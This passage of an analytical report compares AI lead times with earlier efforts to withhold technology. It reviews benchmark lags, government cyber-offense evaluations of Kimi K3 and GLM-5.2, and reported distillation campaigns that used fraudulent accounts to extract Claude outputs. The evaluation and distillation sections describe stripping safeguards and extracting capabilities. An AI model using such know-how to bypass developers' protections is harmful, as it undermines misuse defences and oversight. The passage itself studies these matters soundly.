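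The sizes of these effects are much less certain. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, racing labs stop slowing at 1.7% a month and a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest then explains 44% of the gap on average, less than the failure to count harm to others. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, discounting and ignoring harm to others are enough to push labs past the assumed pace without a contest. The 69-month takeoff also requires a rule that lasts more than four years beyond the racing date. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the risk falls only to 47%.

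κ is the least certain of the numbers that matter for exclusion. The claim that a 12-month lead gives a 55% chance of the prize rests on a value of κ that Gan fitted to an assumed race, without any data on how AI markets reward arriving early. He notes that customers may switch to a later model, in which case κ would be small. If Tan is right about military dominance, it would be very large. In all of these models, the value of a lead drives the race, but none of them shows how long leads in AI last or what they are worth.

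## How well earlier technologies were kept from rivals

Governments have tried to keep several earlier technologies from rivals. These cases show how long their leads lasted, whereas in the race models the length of a lead has to be assumed.

| | What the holder withheld | Means | How long it worked | What ended or preserved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Designs and fissile material | Secrecy, later a treaty with inspections | Four years against the Soviet Union; most states still have none | Espionage and a huge Soviet effort ended the monopoly; scarce material and the treaty limited further spread |
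| Strong encryption | Software products | Export licences | Never well; largely abandoned by 2000 | Published methods and free copying |
| Satellite navigation | The accurate GPS signal | Deliberate errors in the civilian signal | Until 2000 | Washington stopped, but others built their own systems anyway |
| The most advanced chipmaking machines | Machines and know-how | Export refusals, trade secrets | Still working in late 2026 | Specialised suppliers and experienced staff |

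### Nuclear weapons

The United States tested its first nuclear device on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own just over four years later, on 29 August 1949. Soviet agents had penetrated the American project. The most important of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied enough detail for the first Soviet bomb to closely copy the American plutonium design. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Physicists everywhere also learned from the bombing of Hiroshima that such a weapon worked, much as an inventor who hears of Arrow's heat-resistant metal learns where to look.

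Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, yet the Soviet Union took four more years to test one. It spent much of that time finding uranium, building a reactor and extracting plutonium. A weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium, and neither occurs naturally in usable form. The Americans had also spent roughly four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money on plants to make these materials, and only about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

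In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, studied the years 1944 to 1951 and found that such radical plans can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence. The plan still failed, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on building bombs.

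Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them, according to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022). Scarce material keeps the bomb from poor states and small groups, but it doesn't explain why about 30 capable states have none. Some rely on an ally's weapons. Most have also promised, at least for now, not to build their own, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check.

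### The treaty as a bargain

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Countries without the bomb objected that this would make their inferiority permanent and give them nothing in return, so the superpowers revised the draft of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Article III of the final text requires inspections, which must not hamper a country's economic or technological development. Article IV commits all parties to exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

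Stafford and Trager's working paper treats this bargain as a model for AI. A leader and a laggard race towards "transformative AI". Each discovery brings an immediate benefit, may cause an accident that hurts both, and has a small chance of being the decisive one. Under a pact, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same.

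The leader accepts this only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat, and the laggard accepts only if it is so far behind that it would probably lose. In one of the paper's examples, the harm from losing the race is four times the benefit of winning, and both sides cooperate when the gap is two discoveries. The laggard prefers to race when the gap is one discovery, and the leader prefers to race when it is three or more. If the harm from losing is no greater than the benefit of winning, the leader refuses at every gap because it has too little to fear from a race.

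Sharing knowledge with a laggard can keep it out of the race when paying it would fail. A laggard that takes money falls further behind until the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to resume racing, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word.

How closely the treaty resembles this model is disputed. Stafford and Trager cite the historian Dane Swango, who argues that the United States never committed itself to helping states that renounced weapons, and that it also helped some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the other countries would not have accepted the treaty without the promise of help. A more serious problem is that civilian nuclear technology also helps states make bombs. Some of the studies they review found that states receiving civilian help were more likely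 to pursue weapons, although one of these also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers began requiring recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, and the prospect of help persuaded some states to do so.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force but is under strain. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that May's review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found disputes over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the treaty's bargain.

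### Encryption

In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it, to keep secure communications from adversaries. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, say the controls failed because knowledge of encryption spread through academic publications and open-source software, while industry pressed for the controls to be removed.

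Cryptographers published the essential encryption methods in the 1970s, and a competent programmer anywhere could turn them into software that ran on an ordinary computer. Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, appeared in 1991 and soon spread abroad over the internet. A single copy abroad was enough, because everyone else could copy it. The program's supporters later exported the source code legally as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into working software.

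The rules did affect companies somewhat. For years American firms sold foreign customers weakened products with 40-bit keys, which leave an attacker about a trillion (2<sup>40</sup>) possibilities to try, while Americans could buy versions with 128-bit keys. Many foreigners who used their browser's default encryption were therefore poorly protected. But anyone who cared about secrecy could get stronger encryption, presumably including the adversaries Washington worried about.

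### Satellite navigation

The United States used to add deliberate errors to the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, and reserved the accurate signal for its own forces and other authorised users. It stopped adding the errors in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make others build their own systems. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou, and Russia restored its neglected GLONASS. Together the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars.

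This explanation fits Galileo best, since European governments paid for a service that an ally was already giving away. It fits GLONASS less well, because the Soviet Union began that system for its own military during the Cold War. Prestige and industrial policy probably played a part too.

GPS became fully operational in 1995, but Galileo did not begin its first services until 2016, and BeiDou did not achieve global coverage until 2020. Secrecy explains little of the delay, because it was publicly known that a receiver can work out its position by comparing time signals from at least four satellites. The satellites, atomic clocks and rockets were expensive, and few governments were in a hurry to build their own system while GPS was free. The threat of being cut off from GPS gave them a reason to replicate it, when they would otherwise have been content to use it.

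Woodward and Rogoyski expect a similar reaction to the June 2026 order that required licences for foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. However, they think that no state besides the United States and China is on a credible path to building frontier models independently, so most governments now have the motive Europe had but lack the means to act on it.

### The most advanced chipmaking machines

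Chipmakers print the smallest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. A laser in the machine hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns them into plasma, which gives off EUV light. Most materials absorb this light, so the machine focuses it in a vacuum with extremely precise mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* describes more than 20 years of joint work on the light source by ASML, the American firm Cymer and the German laser maker TRUMPF. A rival therefore has to copy a network of companies, each with decades of experience.

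The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, and ASML says it has never sold one there. Daily Sabah's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a Reuters investigation, reports that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it by reverse-engineering ASML's technology and using parts from older machines. According to Reuters' sources, the work would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips, mainly because the team could not obtain optics as good as Zeiss's. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

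ASML built a prototype in 2001 and brought the technology to commercial chip production in 2019. A Chinese team moving at that pace would finish in 2043. It should be faster, because it knows the design works and can take apart parts of the machine, but how much faster is uncertain.

The newest Chinese announcements concern the light source, which is only one component. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a source that it says produces 15 watts, but did not switch it on. Commercial machines need about 500 watts, and experts cited by The Tribune doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, Langdao also seems to measure power at the plasma, before losses in the mirrors, whereas ASML measures it after those losses. In November another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million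 to develop its own prototype source. Its chief executive says the source can already be used to inspect chips and develop light-sensitive coatings, as *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) reports.

China is also behind in the previous generation, immersion deep-ultraviolet machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Chinese production had begun, with limited commercial deployment to follow. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts production at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. A UBS analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* thought in September that mass production was still two to five years away. These reports are compatible if the first few machines are closer to a trial than to mass production.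 The Chinese manufacturer SMEE claims that its "dry" machines, a still older type, match the imaging performance of foreign ones, according to the state-run Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*.

### Physical inputs and ideas

In all four cases, ideas were harder to keep from rivals than the materials and equipment needed to use them. Encryption needed nothing scarce, and controls on it failed. The Soviet Union had a bomb design years before it had the plutonium. Rivals understood satellite navigation long before they had enough satellites. China has hired people who know how ASML's machines work but still lacks the mirrors the machines need.

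Scarce inputs did delay followers, but how long depended on what the follower was trying to do. The Soviet Union wanted a few atomic bombs and hardly cared what they cost. A chipmaker needs a lithography machine that prints accurately all day at a tolerable price, which is a much harder standard. A government that wanted a single AGI at any price would be closer to the Soviet position.

EUV machines are hard to copy largely because of the skill needed to make them. Their Zeiss mirrors contain silicon and molybdenum, which anyone can buy, but the ability to make the mirrors is scarce. People can take part of that ability to another employer, as ASML's engineers did.

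### Where the comparison with AI fails

Training a leading AI model, like making plutonium, takes a large, expensive installation. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at three to five billion dollars, with a power supply of 130 to 180 megawatts. But the finished model is a file, as easy to copy as encryption software, and it can be sent over the internet, unlike a 180-tonne EUV machine. Stealing a bomb design spared the Soviet Union some research, but it still had to make its own plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished result of the training run and needs only enough chips to use it.

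The physical requirement also shrinks faster for AI than for nuclear weapons. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed would fall to one sixty-fourth in four years, the time between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests, while the plutonium needed for a bomb would stay at several kilograms. Limited access to compute therefore becomes a weaker barrier to reaching any given capability, even if the newest models keep getting more expensive.

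The treaty's bargain is also harder to apply to AI. It depended on a rough separation between the reactors that nuclear powers would share and the weapons they would keep to themselves. Inspectors could police the boundary by accounting for uranium and plutonium. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable boundary, since the methods that make it better at medicine may also bring its owner closer to AGI. A leader could offer access to a running model instead of the knowledge behind it, but the recipient would depend on a service that the leader could switch off, as Europe depended on GPS. The recipient would also lose the ability to resume racing, which makes the leader keep its side of the bargain in Stafford and Trager's model.

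## Measured gaps between leading developers and followers

Researchers can measure lead times in AI while the race is still on by giving every developer's models the same tests. The largest American developers are weeks or a few months apart. The best open-weight models, most of which are now Chinese, trail by two to nine months, depending on the test and the method of counting.

### Calculating a lag

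A follower's lag is the number of months between a leading developer first reaching a score and the follower matching it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates this using the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several hard benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60 by the time GLM-5.2 was released, but the calculation doesn't use the leader's latest score.

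Developers release models in steps, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leaders' scores. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to measure the gap in time. One can count from the release of the leading model that scored just below the follower, count from the one that scored just above, or fit smooth lines to both groups and compare the lines. The choice can change the result by months. On an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. Kimi K2.6 was therefore more than eight months behind counting from GPT-5, five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro, and just under seven months behind using a straight line between those two models' scores.

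A lag also grows between releases, so measuring it only on release days gives the shortest lag. The engineer Sebastian Raschka tracks open-weight models, and HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports his figures up to 3 December 2026. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and that score was 93 days old.

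### Open-weight and Chinese followers

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by three months on average since January 2023. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson updated the estimate for Epoch AI and found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

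For each day in the period, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Index scores are uncertain, so they recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

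That test favors the follower. If the follower's best estimate has to be higher than the leader's, the average lag becomes six months. The difference in scores also suggests a longer lag. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The headline figure of four months is at the low end of what Epoch's data support. The change from three months to four is weak evidence of a trend, since the later figure covers only five months.

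Epoch AI finds a longer lag for China. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, and every model at the top of the index has been American. The lag is probably longer partly because Meta, an American company, published some of the strongest open-weight models in the earlier years.

The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also finds longer lags. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in spring 2026 and that the gap was widening. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda and points out that Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap. CAISI's next result, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was a shorter lag. GLM-5.2 performed overall like GPT-5.2, which OpenAI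 had released six months earlier.

Estimates from the autumn disagree even more. In October Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on the benchmark LiveBench, against 83.4 for Anthropic's. A percentage gap like this cannot be converted into a time lag, because it depends on how hard the remaining questions are. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the possible lag at up to nine months, citing tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

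Tom's Hardware gave Intelligence Index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That gap is wide, given that Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind Fable 5.2's predecessor. The score gap and the 64-day lag come from different tests. Artificial Analysis had recently changed the Intelligence Index and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, whereas Raschka uses the first version of another Artificial Analysis index throughout so that he can compare models from 2024 and 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider it a mistake to use one set of benchmarks for every period, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was made. An old benchmark may no longer separate two strong models, but if the benchmark changes, it is hard to tell whether the gap has changed too.

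Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If the lead is seven months and Chinese developers keep their pace, American developers could work at half speed for 14 months before losing it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

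### Rivals at the frontier

The leading American developers are much closer to one another. By one count, the lead on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and a developer typically held it for about seven weeks (the median). The scores that Epoch AI published in May include a particularly busy winter:

| Date | Model that took the lead | Developer | Score | Days before another developer led |
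|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 70 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | 14 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | At least 49 |

Many of these leads are too small to mean much. GPT-5.2 Pro overtook Gemini 3 Pro by 0.7 points, but the uncertainty range for GPT-5.2 Pro's score runs from 150 to 163. The developers were about level. The dates in the table are release dates, so they do not show which developer had a capability first.

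OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are nearly equal, which shows that guarding weights does not prevent replication. Meta, a rich latecomer, has also come close. Its Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026, a level that Anthropic and OpenAI had both passed two months earlier.

In Gan's model of the race, a seven-week lead over two rivals who are tied with each other raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to only about 36% (calculated here from his formula and his assumed reward for a head start). A typical lead at the frontier therefore adds little to a lab's chance of winning, unless the market or the technology rewards a head start far more than he assumes. But this evidence covers only a handful of companies that can spend billions on chips, and it doesn't show that anyone else can keep up with them.

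### Cyber-attack skills

Averages over many subjects are a poor guide to any one dangerous capability, so governments have measured some capabilities separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found a gap of four to seven months between the first closed model with a given hacking skill and the first open-weight model with it. That is how long defenders have before outsiders can strip the safeguards from a model with that skill.

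The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself. GLM-5.2 got as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

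AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had since narrowed. AISI warns that the results cover only cyber capabilities and support no conclusion about other capabilities. It also declines to predict that the gap will stay narrow. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February 2026 or earlier, but in April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded.

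### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. In tests by the evaluator Arena, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible part of websites. It also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking, at a 40% lower price. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the day after the release.

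*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published a week after the release. The testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI scores progress by milestones, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses, so a model can earn points without completing an attack.

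| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws used to run arbitrary code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two most reliable |

The closed models' 76% comes from The Decoder. The zero is more informative than the 32%, since running arbitrary code lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 could do much of the preparatory work but never got as far as running arbitrary code.

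The gap is smaller on the network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts, so it can sometimes complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone first gives it access. The simulated network has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a shorter lag on another set of long attacks. No publicly tested model could solve any of them at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed in July. This result is compatible with the government assessment if followers can complete a task once soon after the leaders do but need much longer to complete it reliably.

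The assessment was preliminary, and it based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap is therefore smaller for a criminal choosing between publicly available models than the one in the table.

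Later in 2026, Epoch AI measured a similar gap with its own cyber index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware then presented this as a gap in overall intelligence, a generalization AISI had warned against.

### How the measurements can mislead

Benchmark scores may make followers look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. These are some of CAISI's scores, in per cent:

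| Benchmark | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (school mathematics) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

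Training on public tests cannot explain the whole pattern, because ExploitBench is public and GLM-5.2 did badly on it. Models also score near the maximum on the mathematics and science tests, and a test on which every model scores above 90% hides any remaining differences. Training on public tests and near-maximum scores both make followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

Leaders also hold models that nobody outside can test. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thezvi accepts a lag of four to seven months only if one counts from public release and ignores Anthropic's Mythos class of models. Release dates understate the lead whenever the leader holds its models back longer than the follower does. Followers may have unreleased models too, but those that hope to win customers by publishing their weights have less reason to wait.

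An average can also conceal a long lag on a particular skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled. Followers' lags on the hardest skills may not have ended yet. Kimi K3 had not managed to run arbitrary code on ExploitBench's targets at all, so its lag on that skill could not be measured in months. An average over levels that followers have already reached leaves such cases out.

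In the other direction, AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. The gap also depends on hardware. A company with a data centre may be four months behind the frontier, while a hobbyist with the same downloaded files is much further behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 has at least 64 AI chips. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below it.

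### A constant lag when progress is fast

The same number of months can mean a small or a large difference in ability. The research organisation METR rates models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. If that length doubles every *D* months and the follower is *L* months behind, then

follower's task length = leader's task length × 2<sup>−*L*/*D*</sup>.

If *L* and *D* are both four months, the follower can handle tasks half as long as the leader's. When the leader can do 16-hour tasks, the follower can do 8-hour tasks. Four months later, the leader can do 32-hour tasks and the follower can do 16-hour tasks, so the difference has grown from one working day to two even though the lag is still four months. With the same doubling time, a follower seven months behind would handle tasks 30% as long as the leader's. If the doubling time fell to two months,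 a follower four months behind would handle tasks a quarter as long.

Whether the difference matters depends on the work. A company that needs an AI to answer customers' letters may not care that a more expensive model could run a two-day project. A model that can reliably finish only half of a month-long research project may be of little use without people to direct it.

Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla fitted lines to METR's data and found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months, with task length doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. If extended, the lines would show open-weight models overtaking closed ones in roughly a year, which is a reason not to extend them. Followers can improve faster than leaders while they are repeating work whose results they have seen, but they lose this advantage once they catch up.

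### From present models to AGI

Nobody knows what score on any of these indices would correspond to AGI, and models may reach the maximum scores on the underlying benchmarks before anyone builds it. AGI also requires competence at nearly all intellectual work, so a follower reaches it only when its models have acquired the last necessary skill. Suppose a follower stays four months behind in programming and seven months behind in visual reasoning. If visual reasoning is the last skill either developer acquires, the follower will reach AGI seven months after the leader, whatever its average lag.

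The larger uncertainty is what happens if AI speeds up the leader's own research. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said that their models already do this. It does not automatically lengthen the lag. Suppose that a developer's rate of progress depends only on how capable its current AI, *C*, is:

d*C*/d*t* = *f*(*C*).

If *f* is the same for both developers, the follower reaches every stage exactly *L* months after the leader, however fast progress becomes. But the same lag means a larger capability gap when progress is faster. If capability doubles every month instead of every four months, a four-month lag corresponds to a sixteenfold difference instead of a twofold one. The lag would look stable in Epoch's series while the leader gained an advantage that no developer has had so far.

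AI may speed up a leader's research more than a follower's. A leader with more chips can run more AI researchers, and it can reserve its best model for its own staff. If its research becomes four times as fast while a follower four months behind gets no faster, then after six months the leader will have done 24 months of work at the old pace and the follower six, leaving the follower 22 months of work behind. If the leader instead sells access to its best model, the follower can use the same AI to speed up its own research, and the lag may shrink. Existing measurements of the lag come mostly from years when people did nearly all of the research, so they don't show which will happen.

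## Reported copying and leakage

A follower that matches the leader within months may have done all the work itself or taken some of it from the leader. Rivals can train on a model's outputs, steal its weights or code, hire the people who built it, read what its developer publishes, or work out a method themselves once they know it exists. Training on outputs, known as distillation, has led to the most detailed accusations, and in September 2026 it became the subject of a dispute between the American and Chinese governments.

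### How a student model learns

In distillation, a developer collects a strong "teacher" model's answers and trains a "student" model to imitate them. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) dates the idea to 2006, when Rich Caruana's team trained a small model on a larger one's labels. Developers routinely distil their own models. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate that Google makes its cheap, fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models.

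A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. In the classic form of distillation, the student learns from all of these probabilities. If the teacher gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the student gives it *q*(*v*), training adjusts the student to reduce

*L* = −Σ<sub>v</sub> *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*)

at each position in the text. A company that sells answers normally reveals only the token *y* that its model picked, so an outsider's student has to learn from

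*L* = −log *q*(*y*).

If the teacher model gives "car" a probability of 60% and "vehicle" 35%, the full probabilities let a developer learn from one example that both words fit, which would take many samples to find out from the chosen words alone. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, discusses this in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He prefers to call what companies now do "training on synthetic data", meaning text written by a model.

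The most useful answers include the teacher's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. For a mathematics problem, the working shows a student which approaches to try and how to catch a mistake, while the answer alone teaches little.

DeepSeek showed how much a student can gain when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It also released several students, which it had made by training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives their scores, in per cent:

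| Model | Active parameters | AIME (hard competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

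Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. R1 has 671 billion of them but uses only 37 billion for each token, so even the largest student is much smaller than it appears in the table.

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. That model scored 47% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size, which was trained to imitate a stronger model.

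### What the student still lacks

The smallest student scores 86% as high as R1 on MATH but less than half as high on the science test. Small models have little room in their weights to store facts. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. A follower that wants a broadly capable model must therefore still train a large one on ordinary text, which takes far more data than distillation.

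A model trained on another model's outputs (a student) must also do its own reinforcement learning. Interconnects says that generating the model's attempts takes most of the compute, and that a student can't use another model's attempts for this. Imitation shows a student what a good solution looks like, but on a long task the student will make mistakes that its teacher never made, and the teacher's transcripts don't show how to recover from them. Some teachers' outputs make a student worse, so working out which ones help is a research problem.

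A model's outputs also reveal little about how its developer trained it. A follower that distils Claude Opus 4.7 gets an approximation of that model, but not Anthropic's secret methods for making the next one. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, concluded in September that Chinese developers who distil American models "can never get ahead of us". Lambert, writing in Interconnects, considers that too strong. A version of Claude Sonnet once outperformed the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of that to Anthropic's distillation of Opus. A distilled model can outperform the original if its developer adds good training of its own.

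Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that Claude's protections against misuse also do not carry over to an unauthorised student. Anthropic's experiments indicate that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the transcripts contain little about either subject, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. If that is right, a developer cannot make its outputs safe to copy just by having its model refuse dangerous questions.

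### The reported campaigns

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said that three Chinese developers had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the developers had gone through companies that resell access. One of them, MiniMax, moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

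In June, Anthropic told two senators that accounts linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in just over six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). In September, Anthropic attributed about 190 million exchanges to five companies, 151 million of them to Alibaba.

| Developer | February account (millions of exchanges) | September account (millions of exchanges) | Period of the September count |
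|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 | 23 | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 0.15 | 12.1 | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 0.4 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 | No count | – |

All of these counts are minimums, and they cover periods of such different lengths that comparing the totals is misleading. DeepSeek's count averages about 860,000 exchanges a day over its two weeks of copying, roughly half of Alibaba's average of about 1.6 million. Alibaba's June and September counts cover some of the same weeks, so adding them would count many exchanges twice.

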